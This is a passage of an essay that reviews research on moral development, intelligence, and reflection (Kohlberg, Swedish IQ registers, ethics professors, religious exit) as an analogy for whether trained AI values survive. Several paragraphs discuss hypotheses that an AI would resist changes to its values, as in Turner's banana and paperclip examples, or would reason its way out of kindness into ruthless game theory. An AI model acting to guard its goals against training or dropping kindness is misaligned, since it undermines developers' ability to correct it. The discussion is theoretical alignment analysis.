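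Intelligence seems necessary but not sufficient for this development. Crain describes evidence that children reach a new moral stage only after they have made similar progress in logic and in understanding other people's points of view. If so, plenty of people should be good at logic but still childish in their moral reasoning.

A higher stage doesn't necessarily mean greater kindness either. At stage 3, people tend to side with Heinz because he loves his wife. At stage 4, many condemn him. They still understand the argument from sympathy, but they give more weight to the law. This is rather like what Soares expects when a mind reflects, because these people have settled a conflict between two values by following a broader principle instead of their sympathy. People at stage 5 may side with Heinz again, but most of the men in Colby's study never reached that stage.

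Researchers have also rarely found adults above stage 3 in isolated villages. Kohlberg thought this was because care and empathy work well enough where everybody knows everybody. His critics reply that the scoring favours an intellectual, Western idea of morality. Either way, the villagers' lower scores are no reason to think they treat each other worse than city people do.

Heinz's choice is a poor test of kindness, because he has to do something wrong whatever he chooses. Eisenberg used stories closer to ordinary life. In one, a boy called Eric is on his way to a birthday party when he meets a boy who has hurt his leg. If Eric fetches the boy's parents, he will miss the cake and games. Preschoolers mostly say Eric should go to the party because he wants to, but some already say he should help because the other boy is bleeding. Older children talk more about being good, and later about how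 they would feel in the other boy's place. Some children are therefore concerned about the hurt boy years before they can give a sophisticated reason for helping him.

### From judgement to action

People who can explain why they should help don't always help. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded that moral reasoning is related to behaviour, but that the strength of the relationship depends on other things, such as how much people care about living up to their own judgements. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, extended the review to 151 studies. They found that moral development had correlations just above 0.20 with altruism, real-life conduct and resistance to pressure from others, and a lower correlation with honesty.

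With a correlation of 0.20, a person in the upper half for moral reasoning has a 56% chance of being in the upper half for altruism. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated* cites studies in which moral judgement explained 10% of the variation in moral conduct, which would raise the chance to about 60%. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo think the link is strong enough to make teaching moral reasoning a sound way to improve behaviour. But people who are already considerate may think more about moral questions, and in that case teaching others to reason better would not make them kinder.

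In an experiment by Sharie McNamee, participants could help a distressed person only by disrupting the study they were taking part in. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* reports that 57% did not help, though 72% said afterwards that helping would have been right, so at least 29% did not do what they themselves later called right. People at higher stages of moral development were more likely to help, even though people at every stage tended to agree about what they should do. Some participants may have thought at the time that they ought to stay out of it, and changed their minds before the interview. In that case they misjudged what was right rather than lacking the willpower to do it.

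Honesty shows even more clearly that reasoning can improve without behaviour improving. Kohlberg's encyclopedia article *Moral Development* summarises experiments that tempted children to cheat. Older children were not clearly more honest than preschoolers, though they could give much better reasons for being honest. *Bridging the Divide*, a study of cheating by students, found that those who believed an act was morally wrong were less likely to do it, but this depended on whether they felt personally responsible for not cheating and whether they made excuses for themselves.

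### Comparing adults of different intelligence

In Sweden, nearly every young man used to take an intelligence test for military service. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the scores of 1.2 million men to later official records of whether each man had given to charity, voted in a European Parliament election or lived in a household with a car that could run on a cleaner fuel. Men in the highest of the nine score categories, with IQs above 126, were more than five times as likely to give to charity as men in the lowest, with IQs below 76.

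Clever men tend to have clever parents, who may also have taught them to give. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins to see whether the twin with the higher score was also more likely to do these things. They also accounted for the men's personality scores from the same military assessment.

| Behaviour | Increase in likelihood for 15 more IQ points, all men | The same, between twins |
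|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. For charity, the difference between twins was 4.7 percentage points, roughly a rise from 18% to 23%. In the published version of the research, the result for cars was no longer statistically significant between twins (described in Petrova, 2026, *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving in massive study*).

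Comparing twins removes the effects of having different parents, but it doesn't prove that intelligence causes generosity. Non-identical twins differ in many genes, some of which may affect both their intelligence and how much they care about others. Differences in income explained little of why more intelligent men gave more, but differences in education explained part of it.

These behaviours may also be weak evidence of kindness. A man may vote to help people like himself, or choose a car to impress his neighbours. The tax records left out gifts of less than 200 kronor (about $20). Petrova adds that less intelligent people may be generous in ways no register records, such as helping neighbours with manual work.

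In a separate group of 581 men, those with higher intelligence scores also described themselves as more altruistic, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation in intelligence. If we treat this as a correlation, a man in the more intelligent half has a 55% chance of being in the more altruistic half. *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2019) also reports a positive link between reasoning scores and self-reported altruism in 518 Chinese students. Empathy was related to both.

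Another possible explanation is that intelligent people care more about how they look to others. They tend to reach higher social classes, and a meta-analysis described by PsyPost found that people of higher class are very slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. These correlations are too small to explain much of the Swedish result, but they fit Byrnes's idea that much of people's good behaviour depends on approval.

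There is similar evidence for moral attitudes. Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale studied 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at ten. They reported in 2008 that those with higher scores were, at 30, less racist, more in favour of women working, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. Education explained part of this link, but occupational class explained none of it.

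It is hard to tell from this whether the cleverer children changed more as they grew up, because nobody had measured their attitudes at age ten. They may have got their liberal views from their parents. Cleverer adults may also be better at recognising which answers sound prejudiced. And a person can hold tolerant views about women and minorities while being unpleasant to the people around them.

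### Crime, cheating and cold-heartedness

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to convictions for violent crime. Among the full brothers in the study, those with a conviction scored about 0.7 standard deviations (roughly ten IQ points) lower than those without one.

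The researchers used a probit model, which turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. For each additional point on the nine-point intelligence scale, the position fell by 0.19 in the ordinary comparison and by 0.10 when they compared full brothers. If a man of average intelligence has a 6% chance of a violent conviction, a man with 15 more IQ points would have a chance of about 2.7% based on the ordinary comparison, or about 4% based on the comparison of brothers.

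Part of the difference between the two figures comes from measurement error in the intelligence test. Brothers tend to have similar intelligence, so error accounts for a larger share of the difference between their scores than between those of two unrelated men. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this alone would have reduced the figure from 0.19 to between 0.14 and 0.17, so something that brothers share, possibly the way their parents raised them, must explain the rest of the drop. Adjusting for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the home town had barely changed the figure.

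Even brothers can differ in other relevant ways, such as impulsiveness. Frisell and colleagues also think that less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse in interrogation and court. And a clever man may avoid violence because he foresees that he could go to prison, whether or not he cares about the victim.

The same problem comes up with cheating. In 2015, Delroy Paulhus and Patrick Dubois pooled studies of students and found that less able students cheated more. But less able students also have more to gain from cheating, because an able student can often pass without it.

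Research on unpleasant personalities offers more direct evidence about motive. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). None of the three traits had a meaningful relation to intelligence, although we would expect a negative one if intelligence made people care more about others. More intelligent people did score slightly lower on the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Greater intelligence may therefore make people less reckless without making them warmer.

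Psychopathic people also seem to understand moral questions fairly well. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual moral decisions (0.16) and poorer moral reasoning (0.10). If psychopathic people treat others badly, it is mostly not because they fail to understand why it is wrong. They differ from the two patients with early brain damage, whose moral reasoning was childish.

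### Cooperation in repeated games

Economists study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player chooses.

Cooperation can pay if the players may meet again. Call the payoff for defecting against a cooperator T, the payoff when both cooperate R, and the payoff when both defect P. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one, so that the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn

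R/(1 − δ)

while a player who defects straight away gets T once and then P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the chance of another round is 75%, the game lasts four rounds on average, and a cooperator earns 12 points while a defector earns 8. If the chance is only 25%, the cooperator earns 4 points and the defector about 5.3.

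Cleverer groups cooperate more in repeated games. In 2008 Garett Jones collected results from 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. The study compares universities rather than individuals, and students at selective universities may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust each other.

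Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this more directly in a 2019 study. They gave people a reasoning test, then had high and low scorers play several games in separate groups. In *Proto et al., “Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Pseudoerasmus (2014) notes that the two groups cooperated about equally often in the early rounds. A gap then grew gradually, and by the end the high scorers cooperated much more often. If they had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more from the start, so it seems more likely that they learned that cooperating benefited them.

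The other games fit this explanation, since intelligence had a strong effect when players had to give up an immediate gain to do better later. In their VoxEU article *Why societies cooperate*, the researchers explain that they also grouped players by personality, to compare intelligence with what they call a good heart and good norms. More agreeable people cooperated more at first, but that advantage faded, while the effect of intelligence lasted.

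One-shot games are a better test of kindness, because a player can't expect the other to repay a good turn or retaliate for a bad one. In the dictator game, for example, one person gets some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Among the studies of this and similar games that Elinder and Erixson list, four found that cleverer people gave less, two found no difference and three found that they gave more. One of the four is *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

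In 2009, Stephen Burks and colleagues tested about a thousand trainee truck drivers in Wisconsin using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one driver chose first and the other then responded. The cleverer drivers were better at predicting what others would do and, when they moved second, distinguished more sharply between partners who had cooperated and partners who hadn't. This suggests that their kindness was more conditional, which could reflect either fairness or self-interest.

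The results give little support to the idea that clever people decide kindness is pointless and become selfish when nobody can return the favour, or to the idea that they care more about strangers. If the daughter in the biscuit example grew up to be unusually intelligent, we should expect her to be good at recognising when sharing will benefit her, but knowing she was intelligent would barely help us predict whether she shares when it won't.

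### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

Intelligence might also help people judge their own conduct by the standards they apply to others. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested something close to this in 2008. They told some American students about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other cars, and nearly 80% said the United States should ban it. Other students read that the car was American and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about half of them thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores were as biased as the rest.

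Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. In 2007 Stanovich and West looked for a link between this bias and intelligence in two experiments with more than 1,400 students, and found very little sign that the cleverer students were less biased. In 1991 David Perkins and colleagues asked people to write down arguments about public issues. People with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side.

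People also tend to think they are less biased than others. In 2012, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found that this blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in more intelligent people, even though they were not much less biased. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a separate measure of the blind spot and found that it had little to do with intelligence. Higher intelligence therefore probably doesn't make the blind spot worse, but it doesn't remove it.

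Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a more worrying result. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some were told the table was about whether a skin cream helped with a rash, and those who were good with numbers usually got the answer right. Others were told the same numbers were about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. In this group, people who were good with numbers did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and the gap was larger than among people who were bad with numbers. Those who were good with numbers seemed to be using that skill to defend what they already believed.

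This effect, which Kahan called motivated numeracy, has not replicated reliably. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to replicate it in 2017. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. The evidence better supports the conclusion that clever people are about as one-sided as everyone else.

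For kindness, this means that greater intelligence won't automatically lead someone to notice that she demands more generosity from her brother than from herself. She may be able to notice it if she tries, but she would first need a reason to try. In earlier work by Stanovich and West, people with higher ability did better at judging arguments fairly when they were told to put their own opinions aside.

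### What intelligence adds

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a theory of how moral reasoning might improve with mental capacity. It treats a moral decision as a calculation that nobody has the time or memory to finish. A person has to limit its breadth (how many individuals and connections between them she keeps in mind) and its depth (how many steps ahead she follows the consequences). At four, the girl may think only about her brother and the next minute. As an adult she could also think about whether giving him money now will make him depend on her later, and what that would mean for his children.

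A person with more capacity can consider more people and look further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues therefore think that developers should let an AI's moral reasoning expand with its abilities instead of having it copy human judgements. But in their model, a formula for welfare already determines what counts as good and for whom, and greater capacity only makes the reasoner better at pursuing that good. A cleverer sister will be better at helping her brother if the formula includes his welfare, but better at exploiting him if it includes only her own.

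This would explain why intelligence is more strongly linked to moral reasoning and to cooperation that benefits the cooperator than to warmth. It also suggests why clever people might give more to charity even if they care no more than others. They may find it easier to think of a distant stranger's needs as real, or to believe that a donation will do some good.

The ideal evidence would track one person's kindness as her intelligence changed and little else did. A 2011 study by Russell James came close, though it looked at declining intelligence. Using a survey that followed older Americans over time, James found that people gave less to charity as their mental abilities declined. He compared each person with her own past, so lifelong differences between generous and selfish people can't explain the result. But mental decline often comes with illness, medical bills and relatives who take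 over the chequebook, any of which could also reduce giving.

The Swedish data are the best evidence that being cleverer does not in itself lead people to abandon kindness. Giving rose at every step of the intelligence scale, and men in the top category were more than twice as likely to give as men of average intelligence, even though they should be best at seeing that a donation costs them money and brings them little in return. But they had the same kinds of inborn social drives as other men and lived in the same society, so we can't infer from this result what intelligence would do without those drives or far above the human range.

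## What happens to childhood values when people examine them

The Swedish records are little evidence of what happens when people ask themselves why they are kind, because a clever man can give to charity all his life without asking. The daughter in the biscuit example might ask herself why she is generous, and notice that she is generous only to people in front of her.

She could then abandon the value, or widen it and start sending money abroad. Or she could rationalise carrying on as before, for example by deciding that foreign charities waste whatever they receive. Rationalising is easy to mistake for stability, because neither her behaviour nor her good opinion of herself changes.

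### Values that protect themselves

Turner thinks a mind that cares about something will usually try to keep caring about it. He imagines an AI that comes to value bananas early in training and still values them later, when it understands roughly how training changes it. The AI can foresee that some experiences would make it value bananas less, and that it would then make fewer of them. Because it judges plans partly by how many bananas they lead to, it avoids those experiences. Turner calls this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. He worries more that training will instil the wrong value to begin with.

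Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, makes the same argument with the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he is against murder now and expects that he would commit it after taking the pill. In another of the entry's examples, an AI devoted to making paperclips would refuse to stop wanting paperclips for the same reason. So the argument applies to bad values as well as good ones.

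Gandhi should also refuse a weaker pill that made murder seem a little more acceptable. But in real life, changes in values are rarely announced in advance, and a person can't refuse a change she doesn't foresee. Turner describes how this might happen to Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man called Rick. She finds his company rewarding, so she comes to value making him happy and having him like her. Converting would achieve both, but changing her religion for a boyfriend would conflict with her other values. Instead, she thinks that going to church once would be respectful and might be interesting, and that she can always stop. She goes, Rick is pleased, and his pleasure reinforces her churchgoing until she believes.

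In Turner's account, Alice's desire to please Rick keeps the rest of her from noticing that she will likely convert. A commenter objected that all her values rely on the same picture of the world, so a prediction available to one should be available to the others. Turner said he was unsure. But the story doesn't need a hidden plan, because each step could have appealed to enough of her values at the time.

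In *robustness of positive values*, Turner guesses that prohibitions such as "don't kill" are easier to lose than a wish to help people. Someone who wants to help looks for chances to do so, and each success can reinforce the wish in a new situation. A prohibition on killing gives a person little to practise, and her other values may lead her to find a way round it. As a counterexample, some people raised not to eat pork still can't bring themselves to eat it long after they have stopped believing in the religion that forbids it.

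Turner also points out that people's values survive large changes in their beliefs about the world. His essay *general alignment properties* gives the example of children who learn that animals are made of cells and still care about them. Physicists likewise still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics. This is good evidence that a value can outlast the beliefs a person held when it formed. But learning about cells gives a child no reason to think that animals don't matter, so the example doesn't test what happens when someone argues against the value itself.

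### Small differences with large effects

Soares starts from the fact that human kindness is inconsistent. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A mind that noticed this inconsistency in itself could resolve it by caring more about people it can't see or less about people it can. The strength of its feelings for the person in front of it doesn't determine which it will do.

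Soares gives the example of a man who greatly enjoys sneering at his opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection he may side with the unease and stop sneering, even though the enjoyment was much stronger. That outcome is good, but Soares thinks an AI could give up kindness in the same way. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches ruthless conclusions when it thinks about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. It might decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with something that wins allies just as well. So even if training gave an AI nearly human kindness, he expects that a slightly different way of resolving such conflicts could produce a very different mind.

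Turner replied in the comments under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares's post criticising his plan for training an AI to value diamonds. Turner thinks the sneering man shows only that people can lose a value when it directly conflicts with other strong values they endorse. Sneering conflicts with sympathy and with wanting to be decent. He argues that an agent that cares strongly about diamonds when it chooses its future goals will reject any set of goals that leads to no diamonds. He still thinks what Soares worries about could happen.

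Another commenter thought a value's survival might depend on how closely it is tied to the part of the mind that does the reflecting. An urge to eat ice cream on seeing it has no such tie, so a person treats the urge as a nuisance to plan around. A different commenter suggested that reflection is a situation like any other, so rewarding a learner for reaching the right conclusion while it reflects should make it value that conclusion on reflection. For a child, that would mean praising her for sharing and also talking with her about why people share.

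Widening values can also weaken some of the original ones. *Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes agents coming to see their old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a girl who shares biscuits, comforts her friends and owns up to breaking a vase might decide that these are all ways of making people happy. She would then have a reason to help strangers, but she might also stop owning up when the truth would upset someone. Ngo thinks this process is the most plausible way for an AI to acquire broad goals that its developers never wanted.

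### Wanting to be a certain kind of person

People have wishes about their own wishes, which philosophers call second-order wishes. For example, someone may want sweets and wish she didn't, or dislike homework and wish she enjoyed it. Byrnes thinks that in humans these wishes mostly come from a source that Turner's argument overlooks.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes accepts that an ordinary planning agent will protect its goals. Wanting to cure cancer makes the agent more likely to cure it, so an agent that values the cure has reason to keep wanting it. But people also have Approval Reward, which responds to their thoughts about themselves, so someone can enjoy being a person who wants to cure cancer, whether or not they ever cure it. Byrnes concludes that the wishes people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress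 their friends and idols.

This source of second-order wishes doesn't inherently preserve existing values. If her friends admire people who change their minds, she will be proud of having changed hers. People choose to travel, study and have children while knowing that these things may change what they care about, and few of them think of it as taking Gandhi's pill. Byrnes also expects reflection to change human behaviour a great deal, because people use it to work against urges they don't endorse. He thinks an AI without Approval Reward would mostly learn to pursue its existing wishes more effectively.

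Other people may affect what someone endorses through love as well as approval. Magid and Schulz (2017) argue that caring for someone includes valuing what that person values, so a morally neutral matter can gain moral importance because a loved one cares about it. On this account, a daughter who learns how much sharing matters to her mother may take it more seriously out of love, even if she isn't seeking her mother's approval.

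If Turner is right, people who sincerely care about others should mostly still care after thinking hard about their values, whoever they spend time with. Byrnes's account predicts that their values will follow those of the people they admire. If Soares is right about human minds too, people who reflect a lot should end up with widely different values, and some should have lost their kindness. People are only a weak test of his prediction because they can't rewrite their own minds, though some of them reflect as part of their job.

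### Ethics professors

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have studied whether professors who specialise in ethics behave better than other professors. For a 2014 paper, they surveyed almost 600 American academics about things like voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. They also checked some behaviour directly, for instance by sending emails that seemed to come from students and seeing who replied. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better or worse than the others.

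Their answers about meat show how reflection can change a person's judgement but not her behaviour:

| Professors | Thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad | Had eaten it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other fields | 19% | 45% |

The differences in what they had eaten could have been due to chance. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on most matters, but these ethicists did report eating less meat.

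Schwitzgebel had earlier looked at library records and found that obscure ethics books, which mostly specialists borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing than similar books from other areas of philosophy. Students may be more responsible for this than professors, and some of the books may just be lost. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that studying ethics makes people more honest.

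These studies count against a simple version of Soares's prediction. Ethicists spend decades studying arguments that nothing is really right or wrong, or that morality is only a device for cooperation, yet they phone their mothers about as often as chemists do. But we don't know how they would have behaved in another career. Perhaps people with unusually strong or weak consciences are drawn to ethics, and reflection then changes them. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. If so, an ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong can see her colleagues eating it and conclude that she is doing well enough. This is close to what Byrnes would predict.

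### Animals and the dinner plate

An experiment published in 2020 avoids the problem that people choose whether to study ethics. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charitable giving.

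The researchers also had receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the proportion of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. So studying an argument can change what people do as well as what they say, though not by much, and the study didn't follow the students for years. The video or the discussion leaders, rather than the philosophical argument, might have caused the change.

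For many adults, concern for animals may be closer to a return to what they thought as children than to the widening of concern for people that philosophers often describe. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom gave children aged five to nine and adults dilemmas about whom to save, and reported in 2021 that almost all adults would save one person over even 100 dogs. The children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as highly as a human's. As they grow up, people seem to learn that animals matter much less, and they probably learn it from others. A student who gives up meat because of an argument in a philosophy class may be recovering a concern for animals that had weakened since childhood.

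Most people who like animals go on eating them, and there is evidence that they rationalise doing so. In an experiment published by Brock Bastian and colleagues in 2012, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards rated the minds of the animals it came from as less developed than people who expected to eat fruit did. They hadn't learned anything new about cows or sheep, but it was more comfortable to eat animals they saw as less able to think or feel.

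People who start with much the same two desires, to be kind to animals and to enjoy eating meat, respond to the conflict in different ways. Some stop eating meat, some decide that cows feel little, and some, like many of the ethicists, admit that eating meat is wrong but keep doing it. This supports Soares's point that reflection doesn't have one natural outcome. But hardly anybody resolves the conflict by deciding that cruelty to their own dog is fine. The core of their concern for animals survives, and they disagree mostly about how far that concern extends.

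Byrnes gives an example of widening concern that seems to depend on social approval. Some people take a well-paid job in order to give much of the money away, which is called earning to give. People unfamiliar with the idea tend to assume that such a person really wants the perks and the status. Byrnes thinks the practice has become more common because a community now admires it. The argument for it was always available, but it may not have been enough to persuade most people when nobody would admire them for acting on it.

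### What economics does to students

Economics students are a rough human counterpart to Soares's AI that prefers game theory to its own kindness, because they learn theories in which people pursue their own interests and defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that economics students cooperate less than other students. In one-shot games for money, they defected about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. In a survey of American professors, 9% of economists said they gave nothing to charity, at least twice the proportion in any other field in the survey.

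People who are more selfish to begin with may choose to study economics. To check this, Frank and colleagues asked students at the beginning and end of a term questions such as whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became somewhat more cynical in a class whose lecturer specialised in game theory, and less so in an astronomy class and in an economics class whose lecturer studied development in Maoist China. That suggests the teaching had an effect. But the students were predicting their own behaviour, and a course could make them franker about it without making them more dishonest.

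Studies of actual behaviour are more reassuring. In 1996 Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Economics classes returned 56% of them and other classes returned 31%. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier looked at students in Zurich, who decide every term whether to pay small sums into two funds for fellow students in need. Business students gave less than others, but the gap existed before their first lecture and did not grow as they studied.

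Daniele Girardi and colleagues, in *Does economics make you selfish?* (2021), tested students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses that differed in content, and compared the changes with those among students taking another subject. They found that none of the courses had a discernible effect on how selfishly students behaved in experimental games or how selfish they thought other people were.

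On balance, the difference between economists and others seems to come mostly from who chooses to study economics. Most students can apparently learn that defecting is the rational move and still do the washing-up for a sick flatmate. That may be because they never apply the theory to themselves, in which case their kindness has not yet faced Soares's test.

### Leaving a religion

Millions of people question what their parents taught them, and many change their minds. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 35% of American adults no longer belong to the religion of their childhood. Another Pew study that year, covering 36 countries and counting all Christians as one group, found that half of South Koreans had left the religious group they grew up in. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% had stayed.

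Differences that large are hard to explain by how much people reflect. Indians and Nigerians have presumably thought about God as hard as South Koreans have, but leaving a religion is much harder where family and neighbours disapprove. This favours Byrnes's account over one in which people examine their values alone.

Reflection plays a part in people leaving their childhood religion. When Pew asked Americans why they had left, 46% said an important reason was that they no longer believed its teachings. But 38% said they had gradually drifted away, which sounds more like fading reinforcement than a conclusion. People who remembered their religious upbringing as good were also much more likely to have stayed than those who remembered it as bad. We would expect this if early rewards matter, though people who have left may also remember their childhoods more harshly.

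A religion combines beliefs about the world with habits of treating others well, and people can lose one without the other. In 2021 Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people in the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and New Zealand who had left a religion, still had one or had never had one. Those who had left tended to fall between the other two groups in their attitudes and feelings, a pattern the researchers call religious residue. In the New Zealand sample of more than 31,000 people, those who had left were still relatively likely to volunteer.

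This is some of the best evidence that kindness can outlast the reasons a child learned for it. A woman who helped at a soup kitchen because God wanted her to may still be there ten years after she stopped believing. But she may stay because she has friends there, and religious families may pass on genes or habits that make people helpful whatever they believe. Related work by Van Tongeren's group suggests that the residue of religion in people's moral attitudes fades with time, so some of the kindness that remains may be slowly disappearing too.

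### Children of the Third Reich

If childhood values resist later argument, cruel ones should too. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth tested this in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked more than 5,000 Germans about their attitudes to Jews. Those who had gone to school under the Nazis had learned antisemitism from textbooks, teachers and youth groups. They then lived for at least fifty years in a country whose schools, courts and newspapers told them that antisemitism was wrong and what it had led to.

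Those who grew up under the regime were still much more antisemitic than people born before or after them. They were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme views across a set of questions. People who were older still, and had finished school before the Nazis came to power, were less antisemitic, so old age can't explain the difference. These older people had lived under the same regime as adults, so the difference seems to come from exposure to its propaganda while young.

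The effect was greatest among people born in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Children there probably heard the same thing at home as at school, and may have gone on hearing it at home after 1945. So we can't tell how much of the prejudice would have lasted without families and old schoolfriends reinforcing it in private. Even in this generation, most people did not give extreme answers. Some may have hidden their views from the interviewer, but many had probably changed their minds.

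Other people resisted the same propaganda. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed more than 400 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, and others who had not. In their 1988 book *The Altruistic Personality*, they reported that rescuers more often remembered parents who explained things to them and seldom hit them, much as Hoffman's theory of induction would predict. These memories were some forty years old, and people who have done something brave may describe their parents too favorably. But if the memories are accurate, the kindness these people learned as children lasted even when acting on it could get them killed.

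The German results fit Turner's claim that early values last, but this is encouraging only when the early values are good, because the same process would also preserve bad ones.

### Knowing where one's values came from

The daughter in the biscuit example knows that her mother praised her to make her generous. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this kind of knowledge ought to trouble people more than it does. He grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained an egalitarian all his life. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he admitted that he would probably have held different convictions if he had been raised differently.

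He illustrated the puzzle with his own education. As a student at Oxford he came to accept a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Students at Harvard, where he might have gone instead, mostly learned to reject it. He didn't think the Oxford students were cleverer or had better arguments, so if he would have rejected the distinction at Harvard, it seemed irrational to keep accepting it. Yet he did, and he found that most people do the same with their religious and political beliefs.

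Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a similar problem on a larger scale. They hold that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs to help them reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true, so people have little reason to trust them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that these are arguments for drastic changes to human values. They propose using such arguments to test AI systems, because a system that becomes misaligned when given one would probably be vulnerable to other arguments too.

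One reply to Cohen, which Roger White made in 2010, is that learning where a belief came from often adds nothing to what one already knew about the evidence and about who disagrees. People learn their multiplication tables from parents and teachers, for example, and would make mistakes if they had learned the wrong ones, but that is no reason to doubt that seven eights are fifty-six. This reply works less well for morality, where there is no agreed way to check the answer.

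Katia Vavova proposed in 2018 that the origin of a belief should worry someone only if it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. If the daughter found out that her mother had taught her to give because the mother planned to borrow money from her later, that might be such a reason. But she needs some moral views to judge whether her upbringing was a bad guide to morality, and if she sets aside every view that came from it, she has none left to judge it by.

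Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, depending on a person's standards for judging it. Someone who learns that she got her standards from her parents can therefore keep them, as long as she still thinks they are good. A critic will object that a fanatic can do the same. Other philosophers, such as David Christensen, think people should become less confident when others who are as well informed and thoughtful disagree with them. That would make people more tolerant, but it might also make them less sure that cruelty is wrong whenever they met a clever enough defender of it.

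Cohen's puzzle is about beliefs, but kindness may not depend on a belief. The daughter loves her brother because they grew up together, and she knows that in another family she would have loved somebody else. This doesn't make her love a mistake, because it was never a conclusion from evidence. If her generosity is mostly like this love, learning its history gives her no reason to drop it, but if it depends on a belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, she has to face Cohen's question about that belief.

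People often keep a moral conviction even when they can't defend it. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most of the students said it was wrong, and many still said so after the interviewer had answered every reason they gave. Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many participants don't believe that no harm was done, so they still have a reason to call it wrong. On either interpretation, the interviewer's answers didn't change these students' minds.

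## The evolution analogy and how it compares with childhood

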